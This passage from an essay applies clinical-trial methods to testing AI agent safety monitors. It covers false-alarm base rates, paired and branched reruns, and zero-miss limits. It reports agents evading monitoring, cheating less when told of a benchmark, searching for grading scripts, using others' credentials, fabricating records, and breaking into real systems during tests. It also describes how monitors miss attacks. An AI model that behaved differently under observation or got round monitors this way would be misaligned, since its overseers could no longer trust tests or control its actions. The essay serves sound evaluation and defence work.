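- About 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless actions are flagged too (999,900 × 0.005).

That makes about 5,090 flags, of which 90 (1.8%) are correct. Individual alerts from the updated Epic sepsis model were correct only slightly more often.

The next table applies some of the published error rates to the same million actions. It treats the rates as if they came from one setting, although the catch rates were measured on selected or artificial cases and the false-alarm rates on real traffic.

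| Monitor | Harmful actions caught, of 100 | Harmless actions flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical example | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| Claude Code, first pass only | 93 | 85,000 | 0.1% |
| Claude Code, both passes | 83 | 4,000 | 2.0% |
| Codex Auto-review | 90 | 9,000 | 1.0% |

Claude Code's second pass keeps about 81,000 harmless actions from being blocked but lets through about ten more harmful ones, or one for every 8,000 false blocks avoided. If each false block wasted ten seconds, 8,000 of them would waste about 22 hours. At this base rate, the second pass is worth using if a typical missed action loses someone an afternoon's work, but not if it destroys a company's main database.

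In the hypothetical example, every flag goes to a human reviewer, who stops half of the harmful actions. In a fifth of those cases, the agent reaches the same harmful result by another route. Half of the harmful actions would have done lasting damage.

| Step | Harmful actions remaining in the count |
|---|---|
| The agent attempts them | 100 |
| The monitor flags them | 90 |
| The reviewer stops them | 45 |
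| The agent doesn't find another route | 36 |
| They would have done lasting damage | 18 |

The gate reduces the number of the 100 actions that do lasting damage from 50 to 32. A monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions has therefore reduced the damage by 36%, assuming that nobody else would have stopped any of the actions.

The reviewer also has to examine the 5,000 false flags. At two minutes each, reviewing all the flags takes about 170 hours, or nearly four hours for every harmful action stopped. If the monitor flagged every harmful action, the share of flags that are correct would rise only from 1.8% to 2.0%. Halving the false-alarm rate instead would raise it to 3.5%.

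If the software automatically blocked every flagged action, it would stop 90 harmful actions instead of 45, but also about 5,000 harmless ones. This is worthwhile if missing a harmful action is at least 56 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. Anthropic says that an agent usually has to retry only once after a false block, so the damage from many kinds of harmful action would meet this threshold. The case for automatic blocking is weaker if the blocked work is urgent, such as repairing a hospital's computer system.

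### How much monitors change what happens

Anthropic tested how often auto mode blocks dangerous commands that people would have approved. It had 1,053 paid professional testers work on a coding task without knowing what the study was measuring. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also checked whether auto mode would have blocked the command.

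| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode stopped 89% of the commands, and the testers stopped 13.6%. Their decisions differed in 806 cases, and auto mode was right in 800 of them. Requiring approval from both would have stopped only six more commands than auto mode alone.

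The testers also became less careful as they worked. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If the human reviewer in the previous example did as badly as the average tester, they would stop only 12 of the 90 flagged harmful actions, not 45. But a reviewer who knows a monitor has flagged a command should be more alert than a tester clicking through routine prompts.

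The testers were working in a practice environment, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, and Anthropic chose an obvious one. The experiment is good evidence that people who click through many prompts miss dangerous commands, but weaker evidence of how often auto mode would do better than an attentive developer on a difficult case.

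If auto mode blocks 89 of every 100 dangerous commands, a developer who had switched off all checks has 89 more blocked than before, and one as inattentive as the average tester has about 75 more blocked. A careful developer who used to stop 95 has six fewer blocked. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the checks switched off, so the first group is large. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan unless a setting overrides this, so careful developers must now choose to keep approving actions by hand.

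Anthropic also describes three dangerous actions that auto mode stopped inside the company. In one, an agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 computing units, which would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of processors. These cases show that the monitor sometimes prevents serious trouble, but three chosen examples aren't enough to estimate how often it does.

### Evidence that monitors avert harm

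No public randomised trial or controlled before-and-after study appears to have counted real incidents with and without a monitor. Anthropic and OpenAI have published some weaker evidence.

Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to run an experiment on simulated harm. The experiment ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against several models, with and without their safety modes. Outside the test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as financial fraud.

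The attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 19.0% of the time with full access and 5.8% of the time in Codex's Auto-review mode. Full access also removes the sandbox, so the test can't separate the reviewer's effect from the sandbox's. The mode prevented simulated harm from attacks, but this may be weak evidence that it would prevent harm from an agent's own mistakes.

None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even with no checks, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, which is two successes in 2,160 attempts if that average covers the same three models. Auto mode therefore had almost no successful attacks to prevent, so the perfect score is mainly evidence about the models.

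The closest evidence from real use comes from Claude Code sessions in May and June 2026. Anthropic used a model to grade sessions that its safety system had already flagged, rating how severe any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

The first of two large weaknesses in this comparison is that users chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends manual approval for sensitive work, where a mistake is more likely to be serious, so manual sessions might contain more serious harm even if auto mode prevented nothing.

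The other weakness is that the percentages describe only flagged sessions. Suppose the safety system flags 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions, and 63 of those contain serious harm. If it flags 3,000 of 100,000 auto mode sessions, perhaps because they run longer, 2.4% of those is 72, so auto mode would have more harmful sessions despite its lower percentage. If it flagged only 1,000 auto mode sessions, 24 would be harmful, fewer than with manual approval. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the number of sessions in each mode.

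OpenAI's before-and-after evidence is weaker. Several weeks after restoring access to its long-running model, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. But it had also retrained the model and given users more control, so the result can't be attributed to the monitor alone. OpenAI also didn't publish the number of sessions. If there were 300 and none involved serious circumvention, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

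Public incident reports can't fill the gap. In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* presented six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, the company cautions that these are individual cases and not a measure of frequency. OpenAI discovered one incident ten days after it happened and another after 22 days. The September case was flagged in 15 minutes, but the incidents are too few and too different to show that detection has improved.

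Total harm could rise even if harm per action reliably fell, because a monitor that spares users from approving each step also encourages them to give agents more work. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often in Auto-review mode, and Anthropic promotes auto mode as a way to leave agents running for hours. If a monitor halves the harm per action but agents take three times as many actions, total harm rises by 50%.

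## How testing AI monitors differs from testing clinical scores

Unlike a patient being scored for sepsis, an AI agent may learn to avoid a monitor's flags. It can also repeat the same task a hundred times, whereas a patient can be treated only once. Copies of the same model share the same faults, while patients differ from one another. These differences make some parts of a clinical test unreliable for monitors, but they also allow experiments that no hospital could run.

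### AI systems can adapt to a monitor and recognise a test

If developers reward a model for avoiding flags, it can learn to stop taking harmful actions or to take them in a form the monitor misses, and the number of flags falls either way. OpenAI counts flags during training and uses them to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. If developers adjusted training until the flags disappeared, a low count would no longer be good evidence that the model behaves well. They should keep some test cases, and preferably a second monitor, out of training, and measure the miss rate again on the newly trained model.

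A model may also behave differently in a test than in real use if it can recognise the test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models using 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. When asked which records came from tests, the models achieved AUCs of 0.76 to 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better than their predecessors. The researchers treat these figures as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, because the models were told to look.

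Transcripts often don't show that a model has recognised a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites work by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. A developer who only searched transcripts for remarks about being tested would have concluded that awareness had fallen.

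Anthropic also checks a model's internal activity for awareness that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the results for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, the internal signals linked recognition of a test to a specific choice the model made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema points out that Anthropic says little about whether those choices made the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

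A model that knows it is being tested can behave better or worse than it would in real use, which distorts the results. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real coding work. All six did worse in the test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a gap of 10 to 37 percentage points. The models wrote that they were being evaluated in 57% to 84% of test cases and 5% to 24% of real ones.

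The models' beliefs about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of the gap. When they correctly guessed that the test was whether they would heed the warning, they heeded it in 61% of runs. When they thought the test was about resisting planted instructions, they heeded it in only 23%, perhaps because they took the warning for a planted instruction. Hsu and Arnesen found no significant difference when they told the models only that they were being evaluated, but stating the right or the wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

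OpenAI adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. In risk-score terms, the test discriminated somewhat between models but was badly calibrated. A developer could use it to help choose between two models, but not to predict how often either would ignore a warning. The test cases only approximately matched real ones, so part of the gap between test and real-world results may have other causes.

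People usually fear that a model will behave better when it is told it is being tested, and a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, did. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34% to 7%, while the share for Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the findings as very tentative, and these figures come from a single artificial task.

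Evaluators can't use a fixed adjustment to correct for a model's awareness of being tested, because even the direction of the effect varies. They can instead build test cases from real sessions, compare the results with similar live sessions, and rerun the tests with a line that states the tests' purpose. If that line changes the results much, the measured rates probably won't carry over to real use. Tests can also understate a monitor's miss rate if the agent misbehaves openly in them, because open misbehavior is easier to spot.

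An agent can behave differently when it knows about the monitor. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment in which ten mostly older models followed a rule about 5 to 50 percentage points more often when told that their answers might be monitored than when told that they would not be. A silent run would miss this deterrent effect, so a test of the gate should give the agent the same information about the monitor as it will have in real use.

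### Running the same task with and without the gate

Evaluators can save the state of an AI agent's task, including the files and the conversation so far, and run the task from that point once with the gate on and once with it off. They then see both outcomes for the same case.

*Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a similar method for comparing models. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details, and has a new model continue them from the same point. For agents, a second language model simulates tool responses using a snapshot of the project and the recorded commands. These responses can contain inconsistencies that let the new model recognize it is being tested.

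Pairing removes the differences between tasks from the comparison, but random variation between runs remains, because a language model chooses its words partly by chance. If n tasks each run k times with the gate on and k times with it off, the variance of the estimated effect is:

(variance of the true effect between tasks + variance between runs / k) / n

Here the variance between runs is the sum of the variances with and without the gate. Suppose 10% of runs cause damage without the gate and 5% with it. The table shows what evaluators need for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

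| Design and source of the risk | Runs per task in each condition | Tasks | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different tasks with and without the gate | 1, in one condition only | 860 | 860 |
| Paired; every task has the same 10% risk | 1 | 430 | 860 |
| Paired; a fifth of tasks have a 50% risk, the rest none | 1 | 310 | 610 |
| Paired; a fifth of tasks have a 50% risk, the rest none | 10 | 60 | 1,200 |
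| Paired; a tenth of tasks always cause damage, the rest never | 1 | 150 | 300 |

Pairing saves the most runs when the task determines the outcome, and none when every task is equally risky. Running each task ten times cuts the number of tasks needed from 310 to 60 but nearly doubles the number of runs, which is worthwhile if realistic tasks are scarce and computing time is cheap.

Random variation also makes single pairs unreliable. In the third row, damage occurs only in the ungated run in 7.5% of pairs and only in the gated run in 2.5%. The gate therefore reduces damage by 5 percentage points, and an evaluator who credited it with the full 7.5 would overstate its effect by half.

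Evaluators can reduce the number of runs further by branching only when the monitor raises a flag. The agent works without a gate until the first flag, when the software saves its state and continues the run in two copies, one that blocks the flagged action and one that allows it. Runs without a flag would be the same under both conditions, so evaluators don't need to repeat them. This is a trial of discordant cases in which each case serves as its own control.

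In the same example, suppose the monitor flags 10% of runs. Of these, 80% end in damage if the flagged action goes ahead, and 30% still do if the software blocks it, because the agent finds another route. Another 2% of all runs cause damage without being flagged, so the overall damage rates are again 10% without blocking and 5% with it. Roughly a dozen flagged runs would be enough to detect the difference, and getting them would take about 120 initial runs. Evaluators would want more runs to estimate the size of the effect.

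### A thousand runs are not a thousand cases

Repeated runs of one model on the same task differ only by chance, whereas patients with the same disease also differ in age, genes and history. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives formulas for paired comparisons that account for related questions. The software library *evalci* (2026) makes such comparisons by resampling whole groups of related runs, because treating repeats as independent makes a result look more certain than it is.

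Suppose evaluators run 50 tasks 20 times each, and half of the variation in the monitor's misses lies between tasks. The design effect is 10.5, so the 1,000 runs provide about as much information as 95 independent ones. All 1,000 also involve the same agent and monitor, so if the developer replaces the agent next month, the evaluators will have tested the monitor on only one agent, and not the one now in use.

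Shared faults also weaken systems in which one model checks another. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three models from different companies on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found stronger correlations among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.

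If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions and their misses are independent, only 1% of harmful actions get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.77, almost 8% do, so the second monitor adds little. Forecasting errors may be a poor guide to monitors' misses, so developers should run all their monitors on the same cases and count the harmful actions that every monitor misses.

### What zero misses can show

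Severe failures are rare, so a good monitor may pass a test without a single miss. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and therefore p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Zero misses in 300 trials therefore give an upper limit of 1%, and one miss raises it to about 1.6%.

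Only harmful actions count as trials when measuring how often a monitor misses harm, because it can't miss a harmless action. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe attempts to evade monitoring in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. At that rate, collecting 300 such sessions would take about 15,000 sessions, and somebody would have to identify the 300 without relying on the monitor. If only one action in 10,000 is harmful, collecting 300 harmful actions would take three million actions.

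Developers therefore write harmful cases themselves or search for them. OpenAI gives AI agents a large amount of computing power to vary tasks and environments until a model misbehaves. These searches have found models using other people's credentials and making up replacement records without telling the user. The searches are useful for finding cases that ordinary use would rarely produce, but those cases are not a random sample of real failures.

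The 3/n limit holds only if the test cases come from the same mix as the cases the monitor will face. Suppose 90% of harmful actions in real use resemble the 300 test cases, and the monitor always misses the other 10%. It could pass the test without a miss and still have a true miss rate of about 10%. If an attacker or an agent learns which actions get through and uses only those, the miss rate approaches 100%.

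The limit also depends on the trials being independent. If the 300 trials are 30 tasks run ten times each, and the monitor always gives the same verdict on the same task, the limit is 10% rather than 1%. Evaluators should therefore list the kinds of harmful action they can think of, test separate cases of each, and report a limit for each kind.

### Judging harm that never happened

Hospitals record deaths, but other clinical outcomes, such as treatment failure in the AI Consult trial, can need judgement. A blocked command has no outcome, so evaluators must infer what it would have done. They can run it in an isolated copy of the system, or have a person or another model judge it.

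Even small errors by a judge can badly distort the count. Suppose software blocks 1,000 commands, of which 60 would have caused damage. A judge who recognises 90% of the harmful commands and mislabels 5% of the others would report 54 + 47 = 101 harmful commands. If evaluators know both error rates, they can correct the judged share:

true share = (judged share − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

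This gives (0.101 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 6%, the correct figure. To measure the judge's error rates, evaluators need commands whose effects they already know, for instance from the isolated copy. They should also avoid a judge built on the same model as the monitor, since it may confirm the monitor's mistakes.

### Models that change before the trial ends

The UKGRIS investigators counted each patient's cardiac events for a year. AI developers can replace a model several times in that time. The newest Anthropic model that Li and colleagues tested in their September 2026 paper was Claude Opus 4.6, but by November Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The cheating result for Fable 5.2 broke a pattern in earlier models that peralice had described four days before.

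Outcomes also arrive much faster than in medicine. If an agent causes serious damage in one session in 1,000 and a gate halves that rate, a randomised trial needs about 47,000 independent sessions per arm to detect the difference. A product with 100,000 sessions a day could supply that many in one day, although some damage would take longer to discover. For common harms, a trial can therefore finish before the next model is released.

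*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (corresponding author Rokas Gipiškis, 2026) recommends fixing the model version throughout a trial. For a monitor, this means fixing the agent, the monitor and its instructions. Evaluators should also decide in advance which changes require a new test. Methods that bound an updated score's effect can help after a small change to the monitor, but a new agent may take actions that no earlier trial included.

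### Tests that can harm outsiders

Patients in a clinical trial normally give consent, an ethics committee approves the plan, and a safety board can recommend stopping early. An AI test, however, can harm people who have never heard of it. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during misconfigured security evaluations.

Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, explains that tests carry special risks because evaluators may switch off safeguards to observe behaviour the safeguards would normally prevent. An agent that fails at its task can also keep trying other approaches, some of which may take it outside the test environment.

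Lu proposes relaxing safeguards only inside an inner sandbox, while an outer boundary that the agent can't change stays in force. A silent monitor records what the agent does and reports only to the evaluators. The evaluators may let a contained failure continue in order to learn from it, but must stop the test if it could affect real people or systems, exceeds agreed limits, or becomes too hard to follow. They must also stop any programs and scheduled tasks the agent has started, and confirm with a separate check that nothing is still running. Lu doesn't test how well this design works.

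Outside assessors offer some independent oversight. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four of them on 16 November 2026. One of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove findings just because they are unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. These terms cover access and publication, whereas a clinical trial's safety board also advises on whether the trial should continue.

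### Averages and worst cases

A clinical trial usually estimates the average effect of a treatment, while an AI safety test is often meant to find the worst thing a system might do. Researchers disagree about how much of the clinical approach applies to AI safety testing.

Gipiškis and his co-authors argue that decisions about deployment and safety require causal evidence, so they want researchers to test AI systems in randomised trials with standards drawn partly from medicine. Their 33 guidelines cover issues such as spill-over between groups and model updates during the study. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) adds that a trial can show that a system improves an outcome even if nobody can fully explain how the system works.

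*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency* discusses trials that compare people with and without access to an AI system, but its argument also applies to monitors. Random assignment would, for example, remove the self-selection that weakens Anthropic's comparison of Claude Code sessions. The paper also warns that a trial supports conclusions only about the combination of model, people and workflow that it tested.

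Averages measured in testing may not hold for systems that adapt. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reports that models search for the scripts that will grade them and reason about what the grader will reward. Removing a model's awareness of the test increased covert harmful behaviour, so an average from an ordinary test could be too favourable. Lu likewise argues that testing an agent can become optimisation instead of measurement of something fixed.

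These concerns are strongest for artificial tests. In a randomised trial during real use, both groups do real work, so there is no artificial scenario for the agent to recognise. Evaluation awareness is therefore a reason to run trials in real use, provided both groups have adequate protection. But the agent or its attackers may adapt after the trial, and the measured average would then no longer apply.

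A trial can also miss rare harms that account for most of the expected loss. Suppose an agent causes a $100 loss in one session in 1,000 and a $10 million loss in one session in ten million. Over a million sessions, the small losses cost $100,000 on average and the large ones $1 million. A trial with 100,000 sessions would include about 100 small losses and have about a 1% chance of including a large one. It would probably measure the gate's effect only on the small losses, which make up about a tenth of the expected loss.

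Searching for the worst case can't show how often a failure occurs. When a team finds a way past a monitor after a million attempts, the failure matters a great deal if attackers can make that many attempts too, but much less if it would take an unlikely accident. A team that finds nothing may simply have searched in the wrong places.

The two approaches can be combined. *The Framework That Survives Bad Models* (Chen, Ohlssen and colleagues, 2025) used data from two randomised trials that measured outcomes from spinal X-rays. It replaced the AI that read the X-rays with bad models, including some that guessed at random. When the AI only supported a human reader, the trials' conclusions held even with the bad models. Developers could similarly test what happens to users when a monitor fails completely.

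Averages are the right measure for frequent, recoverable losses and for the burden of false blocks. For irreversible harm, developers need adversarial tests and fixed limits on what the agent can reach. For example, a network rule can block internet access without evaluating the agent's plan.

### A test plan for one monitor

Suppose a company's programmers approve each of a coding agent's commands by hand, and the company wants a monitor to do this instead. The company could test the monitor in four stages.

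| Stage | What the company does | Size | What it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent run | The monitor scores live commands while users keep approving by hand | Two weeks | Number of flags, and where users and the monitor disagree |
| Branched reruns | Software copies flagged sessions into isolation and continues them with and without the block | 200 flags, five runs per branch | How much damage a block prevents after the agent tries again |
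| Attack test | A separate team writes harmful cases that the monitor's developers haven't seen | 10 kinds of harm, 60 independent cases each | A miss-rate limit of 5% for each kind with no misses |
| Randomised trial | Half of the users switch to the monitor | About 2,300 users per group | Effect on actual damage and finished work |

Before starting, the company defines what counts as lasting damage, such as losing data that backups can't restore or sending a password outside the company. It also sets the largest drop in completed work it will accept. During the silent run, reviewers examine every flagged command and a random sample of the unflagged ones.

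The reruns and attack cases should resemble real work in kind and length. OpenAI found that improving a model's results on tests built from real incidents also made it behave more safely in use. The company should add a line stating the purpose of the test to some cases, and compare the agent's behaviour in those cases with its behaviour in live sessions. All attacks take place behind an outer boundary, and someone outside the product team has the authority to stop them.

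The trial counts damage per user over two weeks, since users who no longer approve each command may give the agent more work. If 2% of users suffer lasting damage with manual approval, about 2,300 users per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 1%. Programmers who share code should be in the same group, which increases the number needed. Reviewers search for damage the same way in both groups, without knowing who had the monitor. Otherwise, the monitor's group could look worse only because the monitor's records reveal more incidents.

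Both groups keep backups and the fixed limits on the agent's access, so neither is unprotected. The safety reviewer checks serious incidents as they occur and can end the trial. After each update to the agent or the monitor, the company repeats the branched reruns and the attack test. It can also keep a small random group on manual approval so the comparison continues as the models change.

The results may conflict. Damage might fall by half in the trial, while the attack team finds a way to get a stolen password past the monitor every time. The company could then keep the monitor for ordinary mistakes and move passwords where the agent can't reach them.
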